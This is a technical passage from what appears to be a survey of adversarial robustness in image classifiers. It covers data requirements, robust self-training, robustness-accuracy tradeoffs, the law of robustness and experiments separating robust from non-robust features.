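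The lower bound is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of order log d. With the numbers above, the proof rules out robust learning from 15 examples, while averaging succeeds with 625. The theorem does not settle whether a better method could succeed with a number in between.

Schmidt and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real images by training networks on random subsets of three datasets. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, their network fitted the training set even under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images.

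### The extra examples need no labels

Carmon and colleagues proved that unlabelled inputs can supply most of the missing information. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train a standard model on the labelled examples.
2. Use that model to guess a label, known as a pseudo-label, for each unlabelled input.
3. Train a robust model on both sets together, with an adjustable weight on the pseudo-labelled inputs.

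The method suits this problem because a standard model trained on a few labeled examples is fairly accurate, and the guesses in step 2 are about unaltered inputs, where robustness does not matter.

In the Gaussian model, step 3 is just the averaging rule applied to the pseudo-labelled inputs. Provided ε²√(d/n₀) is large enough, the theorem guarantees an expected robust error of at most 0.1% from n₀ labels and

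288 · n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀)

unlabelled inputs. The corresponding guarantee for labelled examples has 4 in place of 288. In the worked example, that means 180,000 unlabelled inputs or 2,500 labelled ones, but the constants are generous. A direct calculation shows that ten labels and about 1,340 unlabelled inputs already reach the 91% robust accuracy that took 625 labelled examples.

The proof works because wrong pseudo-labels shrink the average but barely change its direction. An input with a correct pseudo-label contributes μ plus noise, and one with a wrong pseudo-label contributes −μ plus noise. If 84% are correct, the average is 0.84μ − 0.16μ = 0.68μ, plus noise that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by 0.68 changes none of its answers, so only the direction of the average matters, and it approaches the direction of μ. The mistakes depend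 slightly on the noise, since the noise causes them, but this dependence affects only one of the d directions, and Carmon and colleagues show that it does little harm.

On photographs, the standard model's labelling mistakes may not cancel out as well. If it labels every truck of one type as a car, more pictures of that type will only repeat the error. Carmon and colleagues analysed a related problem, in which some unlabelled inputs belong to neither class. If only half of the inputs are relevant, the method needs four times as many inputs in total.

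Zhai, Cai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at the same time in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019). They split a model's robust error into an accuracy part that requires labels and a stability part that does not, much as TRADES does.

### How correct examples can raise standard error

The Gaussian model explains why robust accuracy is low when data are scarce, but not why robust training should reduce standard accuracy. Carmon and colleagues point out that any sufficiently accurate classifier in this model is also robust, and the same averaging rule works for both standard and robust accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* offers a mechanism for the loss of standard accuracy. The paper studies linear regression, where the model predicts a number rather than a class, and assumes that every training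 target is exactly correct: y = xᵀθ*, for some true list of weights θ*.

When there are fewer examples than weights, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. The learner in the paper picks the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero reaches the same solution. Modern networks have many more weights than they need to fit their data, so the training procedure also determines which perfect fit they reach.

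Let θ* = (1, 0, 0), and let the three components of the inputs vary independently around zero, with variances λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10 for the first two. The standard error is the average squared mistake on new inputs:

λ₁(θ₁ − 1)² + λ₂θ₂² + λ₃θ₃²

The only training input is (0, 0, 1), whose target is 0. The shortest θ that fits it is (0, 0, 0), which has a standard error of 1 × 1² = 1.

Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 1. The weights must satisfy θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, and the shortest solution divides the total equally: θ = (½, ½, 0). The new weights are closer to the true ones, since the squared distance to θ* has fallen from 1 to ½. But the standard error has risen to

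1 × (½)² + 10 × (½)² = 2.75

because the learner has put half of the weight on the second component, where inputs vary much more and mistakes cost ten times as much. In this example the extra point does harm whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. If the two variances were equal, it would reduce the error.

The point (1, 1, 0) is an additional correct example, not a small perturbation of (0, 0, 1). The paper also shows the effect with real perturbations, by fitting a smooth curve to a staircase-shaped function. A few training points lie almost on a straight line, and the standard fit is close to that line, which approximates the staircase well everywhere. Adding slightly shifted copies of each point at the same height forces the curve to be flat near the training points. To stay smooth, the curve then has to move away from the staircase elsewhere.

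Both problems go away with enough data. In the three-dimensional case, a third example at (0, 1, 0) would set all the weights to their true values. The cost comes from scarce data combined with a preference for short solutions regardless of how the inputs vary, so it is not intrinsic.

The same paper proves that robust self-training removes this loss of accuracy in noiseless linear regression. In the paper's version of the method, the weights must fit the labelled data and give the same prediction for an input and every permitted change to it. Of the weights that meet these conditions, the method uses those whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the standard model's. The resulting model has a standard error no higher than the standard model's, and its robust error equals its standard error.

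If we measure the distance between two lists of weights by the average squared difference between their predictions, a model's distance from θ* is its standard error. The permitted weights form a flat set, like a line or a plane, that contains θ*. Robust self-training moves the standard model to the nearest point of that set. By Pythagoras' theorem, this move cannot take the model further from any point in the set, including θ*, so it cannot increase the standard error.

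If the learner in the example keeps the constraint θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 but chooses its weights this way, it gets θ = (10/11, 1/11, 0), with a standard error of about 0.09. Unlabelled inputs help because they show that the second component varies more than the first. The guarantee also holds for any standard model that fits the labelled data perfectly, even one that has learned from unlabelled inputs, so the comparison does not favour the robust model.

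None of this automatically applies to deep networks. The theorem assumes unlimited unlabelled inputs from the right distribution, a true function that the model can represent exactly, and perturbations that never change the correct answer. It also requires the robust model to satisfy its constraints perfectly, while adversarial training only approximates the worst perturbation. The step that uses Pythagoras' theorem can also fail, because the functions a network can represent do not form a flat set, and the nearest point of a curved set may be further from the truth than the starting point. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether self-training helps networks, and a later section describes them.

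### When more data widens the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that the difference between standard and robust models need not shrink steadily as data accumulate. They used the Gaussian model, with the same mean μ₀ and noise σ₀ for every feature, but limited each weight to the range from −1 to 1. They also replaced the error rate with a linear loss, −y·wᵀx, which falls without limit as the score for the correct label rises.

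Both kinds of training compute, for each feature, the average of the feature times the label over the n training examples. Standard training sets the weight to +1 or −1 according to the sign of that average. Robust training does the same if the absolute value of the average is larger than ε, and otherwise sets the weight to zero, because an attacker could cancel a signal that small.

With very few examples, the averages are so noisy that most exceed ε by chance, and the two models use nearly the same features. As n grows, the averages settle towards μ₀. If ε is smaller than μ₀, many averages fall below ε for a while and the robust model discards those features, but eventually all the averages end up above ε and the gap closes. With μ₀ = 1, σ₀ = 2 and ε = 0.5, the gap in loss per feature is about 0.01 with one example, 0.11 with 16 and less than 0.01 with 100. The closer ε is to μ₀, the longer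 the gap keeps growing, without any upper limit. If ε is larger than μ₀, the robust model ends up discarding every feature and the gap never stops growing. (Chen and colleagues give its limit as 2μ₀ per feature, but with the loss they define it is μ₀.)

The two models can differ in this loss and still have nearly the same accuracy. With 1,000 features and 16 training examples, the loss gap in this setting is near its widest. The average score for the correct label is about 954 for the standard model and 840 for the robust one. Both averages are more than 14 standard deviations above zero, so both models classify practically every input correctly.

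*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) describes a case in which standard accuracy falls as training data is added. The inputs lie in columns, each with one positive point a distance μ above a horizontal axis and one negative point the same distance below it. In a column with no training data, the learner leaves its boundary on the axis and classifies both points correctly. Suppose the attacker can move a point by more than 2μ. To protect a positive training point, the learner must then move the boundary down past the negative point, which it misclassifies as a result. Each column that gets its first training point therefore adds errors. With ten columns, the expected standard error is zero before training, about 33% after ten examples and close to 50% after a hundred.

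In both cases of permanent harm, the attacker can push inputs of one class onto the other, so no robust classifier exists and the loss of accuracy is intrinsic, as in the Tsipras model. With a smaller attack budget, the gap in the Gaussian model always closes eventually, but it may widen first. We therefore can't tell what would happen with unlimited data from an experiment in which the gap grows over some range of training-set sizes.

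### Models too simple to be robust

More data cannot help a model that cannot represent the robust classifier. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which each of the input's d numbers equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. The attacker can change every number by up to ½.

With d = 40,000, the sum of the numbers has the same sign as the label 99.997% of the time. The sum averages 800 in the direction of the correct label, but an attacker can shift it 20,000 the other way, so classifying by the sign of the sum has essentially no robust accuracy. Rounding each number to the nearer of −1 and +1 before adding undoes the attack and gives 99.997% robust accuracy. This robust classifier loses no accuracy, but it is not linear.

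Among linear classifiers, there is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A classifier that uses only one number is right 51% of the time, with or without an attack. One that adds up three numbers is right 51.5% of the time without an attack, but under attack it is right only when all three match the label, which happens 13.3% of the time. Nakkiran proved that for all classifiers that add up some subset of the numbers, robust error approaches 100% as standard error approaches zero. Someone who tested only such classifiers could easily conclude that the task itself forces the trade-off.

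Schmidt and colleagues studied nearly the same distribution and found that the amount of data needed also depends on the family of models. Linear classifiers again needed many extra examples to become robust, but rounding the inputs first made a single example enough. In their experiments, adding a similar thresholding step to the network greatly reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST, whose digits are almost purely black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where colours vary continuously.

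Rounding takes little computation, so Nakkiran also built a case in which robustness takes a great deal. The input is a string of random bits z plus one additional number, and the label is a complicated function g(z). The additional number is ε when g(z) = 1 and 0 otherwise, so a standard classifier can read it and always be right. An attacker can erase that number, so a robust classifier has to compute g from the bits. If g is hard enough, every classifier that runs in less than exponential time is barely better than guessing under attack, although a perfect robust classifier exists. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but adds that for robustness to be out of reach in practice, g need only be too hard for the networks in use.

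*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* argues that deep networks are not well described as lacking capacity, since they can fit even randomly labelled data. The accurate and robust networks that Yang and colleagues trained on test pictures also suggest that capacity is not what is missing.

### How many parameters a smooth fit requires

Fitting data smoothly may take a much larger network than merely fitting them. The smoothness of a function is usually measured by its Lipschitz constant L, the most that its output can change per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020), Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that a network with a single hidden layer needs about one neuron per training point to fit generic data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved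 a version for almost any kind of model with p adjustable parameters of moderate size. If the labels contain some noise, a function that fits n training points in d dimensions more closely than the noise level must have

L ≥ c·√(nd/p)

Here c depends on how far below the noise level the fit goes, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. About n parameters are enough to fit the points, but keeping L from growing takes about nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, nd is about 154 million. The lower bound on L would be ten times as high for a network with a hundredth as many parameters.

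The proof is a counting argument. It assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which any smooth function stays near its average on almost all inputs. The share of inputs on which the function is far from its average is at most about e^{−d/L²}. To fit random labels of +1 and −1, a function must be far from its average on a sizeable fraction of the n training points, and the probability that a given function does so is at most about e^{−nd/L²}. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so p must be about nd/L² or more for at least one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels.

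Bubeck and Sellke also showed that about nd parameters are enough. Their construction places a smooth bump of height yᵢ at each training input xᵢ. Each bump needs d numbers for its location and one for its height. The resulting function is smooth and fits the training set perfectly, but it is useless as a classifier because, in high dimensions, a new input is almost always too far from every bump, where the output is zero.

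The construction shows that the law concerns training data, not accuracy on new inputs. The law does not imply that a small robust model must be inaccurate. If the true pattern is simple and smooth, a small model could learn it without fitting the noise in the labels, and so be both accurate and robust. Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that the law would not apply if training stopped once the error reached the noise level. To apply it to photographs, they tentatively treat the hard part of the task as noise. On that reading, a network that is too small must either fail to fit some of the hard examples or become less smooth. The required size also grows in proportion to n, so increasing the data tenfold to fix a shortage of examples may require a network ten times as large.

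Bubeck and Sellke suggested, in what they called a highly speculative estimate, that good robust models for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. Because photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images, they replaced the number of pixel values with a smaller "effective dimension", which they assumed was a couple of orders of magnitude lower. They also cited a published estimate that puts the effective dimension at only about 40. With 14 million images, that would give roughly 560 million parameters, which networks of the time already had. The prediction therefore depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which nobody has measured reliably.

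The factor of d also depends on isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped that assumption and obtained a bound of order √(n/p) for any bounded data. For CIFAR-10, this bound requires about 50,000 parameters instead of 154 million. They also proved that L must be at least of order n^{1/d} however large the model is, but this barely restricts L for CIFAR-10, where n^{1/d} is 1.004.

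Later work has strengthened the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the original conjecture, up to a logarithmic factor, for networks built from straight-line pieces, such as ReLU networks, with weights of any size. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) extends the general version to data with weaker concentration and to examples that depend on one another. Peter also cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one simple type of model stays fragile at every size, while another becomes robust at about nd parameters. Adding parameters may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

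The law's implications for robust accuracy on new pictures are still unclear. Bubeck and Sellke called this link "a fantastic open problem", and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) made a start on it. The paper shows that a sufficiently smooth function that fits noisy labels too closely must do worse under attack on new data than on its training data, because no function can predict the noise in new labels. Its general lower bound on L has the same n^{1/d} form as Wu and colleagues' bound. The bound contains no parameter count, so engineers cannot use it to work out how large a robust network should be.

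## Experiments that separate robust from non-robust features in the data

Several of the proofs above assume data in which fragile patterns help to predict the label. To test whether photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues made four altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set, trained new networks on each with standard training, and tested those networks on the original test pictures. Since they never used adversarial training on the altered sets, any robustness in the new networks has to come from the data.

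### Matching a network's activations

Ilyas and his co-authors intended their "robust set" to contain only the features that a robust network uses. They began by adversarially training a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The last layer of this network is a linear classifier, so its choice of label depends only on the numbers that reach that layer. These numbers, called activations, are the network's features. The researchers then went through the training pictures one at a time:

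1. Record the robust network's activations for the picture, say a truck.
2. Pick another training picture at random, whatever its class, say a frog.
3. Change the frog picture's pixels in 1,000 steps of gradient descent, to bring its activations as close as possible to those of the truck.
4. Add the changed picture to the new set with the label "truck".

The changed picture has nearly the same robust features as the truck. Whatever remains of the frog should not help predict the label, because the researchers chose the frog without regard to the label. This reasoning assumes that step 3 does not change any feature that the robust network does not use, which the researchers could not check directly.

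The same steps produce the "non-robust set" when a standard network replaces the robust one. Each picture in this set looks more like its starting picture than its target, so a person sees, for example, a frog labeled "truck".

| Training data and method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, standard training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
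| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust set, standard training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust set, standard training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust set produced a partly robust network, so standard training does not make networks fragile regardless of the data. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) concluded that no single ingredient of ordinary training, such as gradient descent or the ResNet architecture, fully explains the fragility. They did not attribute it to the dataset alone either, since some architectures may learn non-robust features more readily than others.

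The non-robust set serves as a control. Its pictures went through the same procedure, but networks trained on them had almost no robustness, so the procedure alone does not make networks robust. The 87.7% accuracy also shows that a network can learn to classify real photographs from a training set that looks mislabelled to people. Ilyas and colleagues considered whether the altered pictures might just encode the original network's weights, but networks of other designs gave the same results.

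The robust set transfers only part of the original network's robustness. With an attack budget of 0.25, a network trained on one version of the set withstood attacks on 77.3% of the altered training pictures, 62.5% of new pictures altered in the same way, and 48.3% of the original test pictures. Some robustness is therefore lost on new pictures, and more is lost because altered pictures differ from real ones. The network's standard accuracy is also about five points below that of the robust network that supplied the features. Part of the drop in standard accuracy from 95.3% to 85.4% must therefore come from the way the set was made, so the drop is a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust.

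### Relabelled adversarial examples

The other two sets consist of ordinary adversarial examples. For each training picture, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class and used 100 steps of PGD to alter the picture, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, so that a standard network would assign it to that class. They then labeled the altered picture with the target class. In the random-label set, they drew the target at random from all the classes. In the fixed-label set, they always used the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". The changes are almost invisible, so nearly all the labels look wrong to a person.

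They did the same on Restricted ImageNet, with a budget of 3 for its larger pictures. The networks trained on these sets had the following accuracies on the original test pictures:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing at random would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the two altered sets still scored about 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set with the same ten classes, so years of tuning on the original test set don't fully explain their accuracy. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because dogs account for 118 of its 203 original classes. If each class supplies equally many test pictures, a program that always answered "dog" would score 58%.

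The random-label set tests whether adversarial changes carry any information about the target class. Engstrom and colleagues describe two possibilities. In "World 1", attackers exploit networks' sensitivity to directions that have nothing to do with the real classes. A network trained on the relabelled pictures would learn useless patterns and do no better than chance on real pictures. In "World 2", attackers reverse patterns that do help to classify real pictures. The network's 63.3% accuracy on real pictures rules out World 1 as a complete explanation.

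The fixed-label set is a stricter test because its robust features are paired with the wrong label. A network that learned them would label a cat as a deer. The network trained on this set gave the shifted label for 16.2% of the test pictures and the correct label for 43.7%, so it had relied more on the non-robust features that the attack added than on the visible animal. Ilyas and colleagues also built a version with adversarial examples for a robust network, whose features small changes barely affect. A network trained on that version gave the shifted label for 65.5% of the test pictures and the correct label for 5.8%.

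This experiment also answers a doubt about the definition of a non-robust feature, which allows such a feature to combine a robust, informative pattern with a fragile, uninformative one. An attack on that combination would reverse only the uninformative part. The informative part would still indicate the original class, so the network would learn the shifted labels.

To explain why adversarial examples for one network often fool others, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on a fixed-label set made with a ResNet-50. The designs that scored higher on the original test pictures after this training were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after standard training. A plausible reason is that these designs tend to learn the same fragile features as the ResNet-50.

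These experiments show that networks can learn from non-robust features, and the fixed-label result suggests that they may prefer them. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) examined this preference by measuring, during training, how well networks could classify versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN images that isolated either robust or non-robust features. Under standard training, the networks learned mainly the non-robust features. Adversarial training suppressed the learning of these features and strengthened the learning of robust ones. However, the test images were generated using a standard network and an adversarially trained one, so the measurements may partly reflect how much each new network resembles the one used to generate the images.

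### Adversarial examples that carry no useful features

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran objected that some adversarial examples belong in World 1. An ordinary attack on a dog picture may make it bluer because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky, and a network can learn from that blue tint. Nakkiran looked for attacks that avoid such clues. The method trains ten more networks of the same design, each from a different random start, and changes the picture x to minimise

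L(f, x, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true class)

Here f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the ten others. The first term pushes f towards the target class, and the second keeps the other networks predicting the true class. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these attacks fooled f 98.6% of the time, but they made a newly trained network predict the target class only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD attacks transferred 52.1% of the time.

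Nakkiran then rebuilt the fixed-label set with both kinds of attack. A network trained on the PGD version reached 23.7% accuracy on the original test pictures, while one trained on the non-transferring version reached 2.5%. The second network scored below chance because it had learned to match the visible animal to its wrong label, and it gave the shifted label for 75.9% of the test pictures. The non-transferring adversarial examples contained nothing useful about the target class.

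A toy example shows how such faults can arise. Each picture is entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50, until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training labels. A change of 0.01 could then flip its prediction on almost every test picture. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. Further training made it fit the wrong labels, so its output had to change sharply between nearly identical pictures.

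Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their thesis requires only that some do, because those would remain even if every bug were fixed. They also saw the failure to transfer as support for their account, since an attack that avoids shared features should not fool other networks. Their reply is weaker where it notes that networks trained on their fixed-label set follow the fragile features more than the robust ones. In Nakkiran's version with ordinary ℓ∞ attacks, networks followed the robust features more, giving 40.4% shifted answers and 23.7% correct ones. How strongly networks prefer fragile features therefore depends on how the experiment is set up.

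Nakkiran also inferred from the fixed-label result that an attacker could corrupt a network without changing any training label. If the attacker makes the same invisible changes but leaves the correct labels in place, a network trained on the pictures should learn to associate the fragile features of deer with the label "cat", and would then misclassify real deer as cats. By the figures of Ilyas and colleagues, such an attack could shift the labels the network gives to 43.7% of the test pictures.

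### Leaked robust features and copied networks

The accuracy of networks trained on the random-label set could also come from robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that an attack can strengthen these slightly, even if it cannot reverse them. Suppose a robust feature equals +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and the attacker can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts uncorrelated with the assigned label. The attack moves it by 0.1 towards that label, which creates a correlation of 0.1 that a network can learn from. If every cat is instead labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the correlation starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9, so the feature still points firmly to the wrong answer.

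To measure the leak, Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier, whose robustness can be proved exactly, and trained a new linear classifier on these features alone. After training on the random-label set, it classified 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but the corresponding figure in Ilyas and colleagues' paper is 63.3%. Guessing scores 10%, so the leak could account for about a quarter of what the network learned beyond chance. The share is perhaps larger, because a deep network could use robust features that a linear one cannot. On the fixed-label set, Goh's classifier scored 6.8%, which is below chance and gives no sign of a leak.

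Ilyas and his co-authors accepted the point and said they had designed the fixed-label set partly to deal with it. The 43.7% accuracy from that set is therefore better evidence for useful non-robust features than the higher accuracy from random labels.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected more broadly that wrong labels from a trained network carry information about that network even when the pictures are unaltered. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes, labelled the training pictures with its predictions, and kept only the 18,768 it had misclassified. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled pictures scored 49.7% on the original test set. In another experiment, a network trained on pictures of clothing labelled by a digit classifier learned to recognise handwritten digits with 91.0% accuracy. Wallace concluded that these results,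 like those of Ilyas and colleagues, are cases of distillation, in which one network learns to copy another.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that distillation occurs, but argued that the new network learns the original network's features. If the original network calls a horse on grass a frog because of the green background, the new network can learn that green suggests a frog, which is often true. They also pointed to Nakkiran's non-transferring examples, whose labels also match the original network's predictions. A new network trained on those examples did not recover the original network's behaviour. Matching labels are therefore not enough, and the pictures must also contain features that help on real data.

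### Learning without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised classification, where a network learns from labelled pictures. They used three methods that learn from pictures without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove added noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal features and tested it on real pictures.

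Li and her co-authors measured a dataset's usefulness by dividing the resulting accuracy by the accuracy from the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four ways of learning was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the non-robust set kept 64.5% of the original accuracy in supervised learning but only 14.1% with a diffusion model. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

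Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised designs but poorly between learning methods. In one test with contrastive learning, changes that raised the contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. When Li and her co-authors simplified the attack to push a picture's internal features away from their original values, accuracy fell to 33.2%. They acknowledge that the separation between methods is therefore not absolute.

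Their result limits what one can call a "real" feature, but it does not refute the usefulness that Ilyas and colleagues measured. Training without labels does little to make a network keep a faint pattern, since a task such as filling in a missing patch depends mostly on large shapes and colours. Low accuracy after such training suggests that the network discarded the pattern, which may still have been strongly correlated with the label. The loss of accuracy from robust training concerns classification, where a shortcut that works on new pictures is as useful as any other evidence.

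The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, similarly distinguishes whether a feature is useful from whether it is real. For example, a lens flare can help someone predict where the sun is, but the camera produces it. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of such artefacts in deep learning before they can say which inscrutable features are properties of the world.

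### How robust the robust set is

Li and co-authors also doubted the other half of the original result, that removing non-robust features makes a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues had tested their networks with PGD and one other attack. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) applied AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, to networks trained on a robust set, and found robust accuracies of 0.02% for a simple network and 0.98% for AlexNet, an older design. The networks did well against AutoAttack's first component and badly against the others. The paper attributes their apparent robustness to overconfidence, which makes the gradient vanish.

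Li and colleagues found less extreme results. Their network scored 12.4% under the same attack when they randomly flipped and shifted the pictures during training, and 4.3% without these changes. The 2022 paper left out such changes, which may explain part of the difference. Under AutoAttack with the original ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the network scored about 19%, not far below the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues measured. The 4/255 test is harsher, since changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by that amount gives a change with an ℓ2 length of 0.87. The network keeps some robustness on the test for which Ilyas and colleagues built the set, but far less than adversarial training provides.

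One possible explanation, which combines this result with Nakkiran's objection, is that the robust set might protect a network from attacks on features but leave its bugs in place. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test this. They call an adversarial example a "bug" if it neither adds nor removes features of the data. To identify bugs, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts. The copies should learn much the same features as the original but have different accidental faults, so an attack that alters features should also change the copies' predictions, while a bug should leave them unchanged.

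The score for each adversarial example is

JSΔ = (distance between the copies' average predictions for the original and the altered picture) / (typical distance for two ordinary pictures of the two classes)

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are. A score of 1 for an attack that gets a cat image labeled "truck" means the copies' predictions changed as much as they would between an ordinary cat and an ordinary truck. A score near 0 indicates a bug.

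Crawford and her co-authors checked the score against the behaviour expected of real features. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes rarely affect the features a network has learned, because it saw such changes during training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time under these changes. Examples built not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to the correct label. Training on non-transferring examples with random labels gave 11.3% accuracy on real test pictures, compared with 62.0% for ordinary adversarial examples.

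They then scored the successful attacks on three ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 data:

| Training | ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Standard, on the robust set | 3/255 | 42.2% | 40.3% |
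| Standard, on the robust set | 8/255 | 2.0% | 9.6% |

Against the standard network, most successful attacks with the smallest budget exploit bugs, while nearly all successful attacks with the usual budget of 8/255 change features. Nakkiran can therefore be right about small attacks, and Ilyas and colleagues about larger ones. The adversarially trained network resists both kinds of attack better, and an attacker needs a much larger budget to change its features.

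At 8/255, standard training on the robust set gives a robust accuracy of only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Undetected bugs cannot explain most of this gap, because over 90% of the successful attacks at that budget score above 0.10. Crawford and colleagues conclude that networks trained on the robust set still use non-robust features. To check this further, they repeated the activation-matching procedure, replacing the original robust network with one of these networks. The new pictures looked like those in the non-robust set, with little visible trace of the class on their labels.

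Their explanation is that a robust feature can be made up of many useful but fragile ones. The robust network may, for example, combine thousands of faint signals into a stable response to the shape of a wheel. When researchers copy that response into a picture, they also copy the faint signals, which a network with standard training can then use separately. A dataset therefore does not fully determine which features a network will learn from it. Even so, a network trained on the robust set scores 42.2% at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the original pictures.

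Both measures have limits. The attack in these tests targets one chosen class, which is easier to resist than AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies are probably too high. Crawford and her co-authors also acknowledge that bugs and feature-based attacks probably lie on a continuous scale, and that their score would fail for designs whose copies learn different features. A low score also can't be used to identify what caused a bug. One possible cause is superposition, which the next section discusses.

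Removing a bug need not make a network less accurate, because a bug contains no information about the class. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At an attack budget of 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%, and the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. Earlier work had found that the method does not reduce standard accuracy. But its features were as fragile as a standard network's: an attacker could alter them with an average ℓ∞ change of 0.013, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. At 3/255, its robust accuracy was only 7.5%. Some robustness to very small attacks thus seems possible without losing standard accuracy, while resistance to larger ones requires different features.

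### Medical images and changed conditions

Most of the experiments above used everyday photographs. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five kinds of small medical image, including tissue samples, chest X-rays and retinal scans. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. Networks trained on the relabelled adversarial examples scored 59.2% on tissue samples (chance is 11%) and 81.6% on chest X-rays (chance is 50%). Because the labels were random, some of this accuracy could come from the leak that Goh described.

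Mouton and colleagues also trained robust networks with TRADES. On test images like those used in training, these were 2 to 12 points less accurate than standard networks. They then tested all the networks on images altered by blurring, noise, compression or a change of contrast, which none of the networks had trained on. On these altered images, the robust networks were 8 to 33 points more accurate for every dataset except the chest X-rays.

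| Images | Network | Familiar images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | Standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue samples | Robust | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Robust | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The networks that had learned only from adversarial examples also lost much of their accuracy on altered images, which suggests that non-robust features cause the drop. The evidence is indirect, because TRADES changes more about a network than its use of these features. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that training on altered images might have helped the standard networks catch up, and that artificial changes may not represent the differences between real hospitals. But if the pattern holds across real hospitals, one whose scanner differs from the one used for the training data could get better diagnoses from a robust network, even one that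 scores ten points lower on the original test set. Robust training would then lower accuracy only on data like those used in training.

### Why useful fragile features need not make robustness costly

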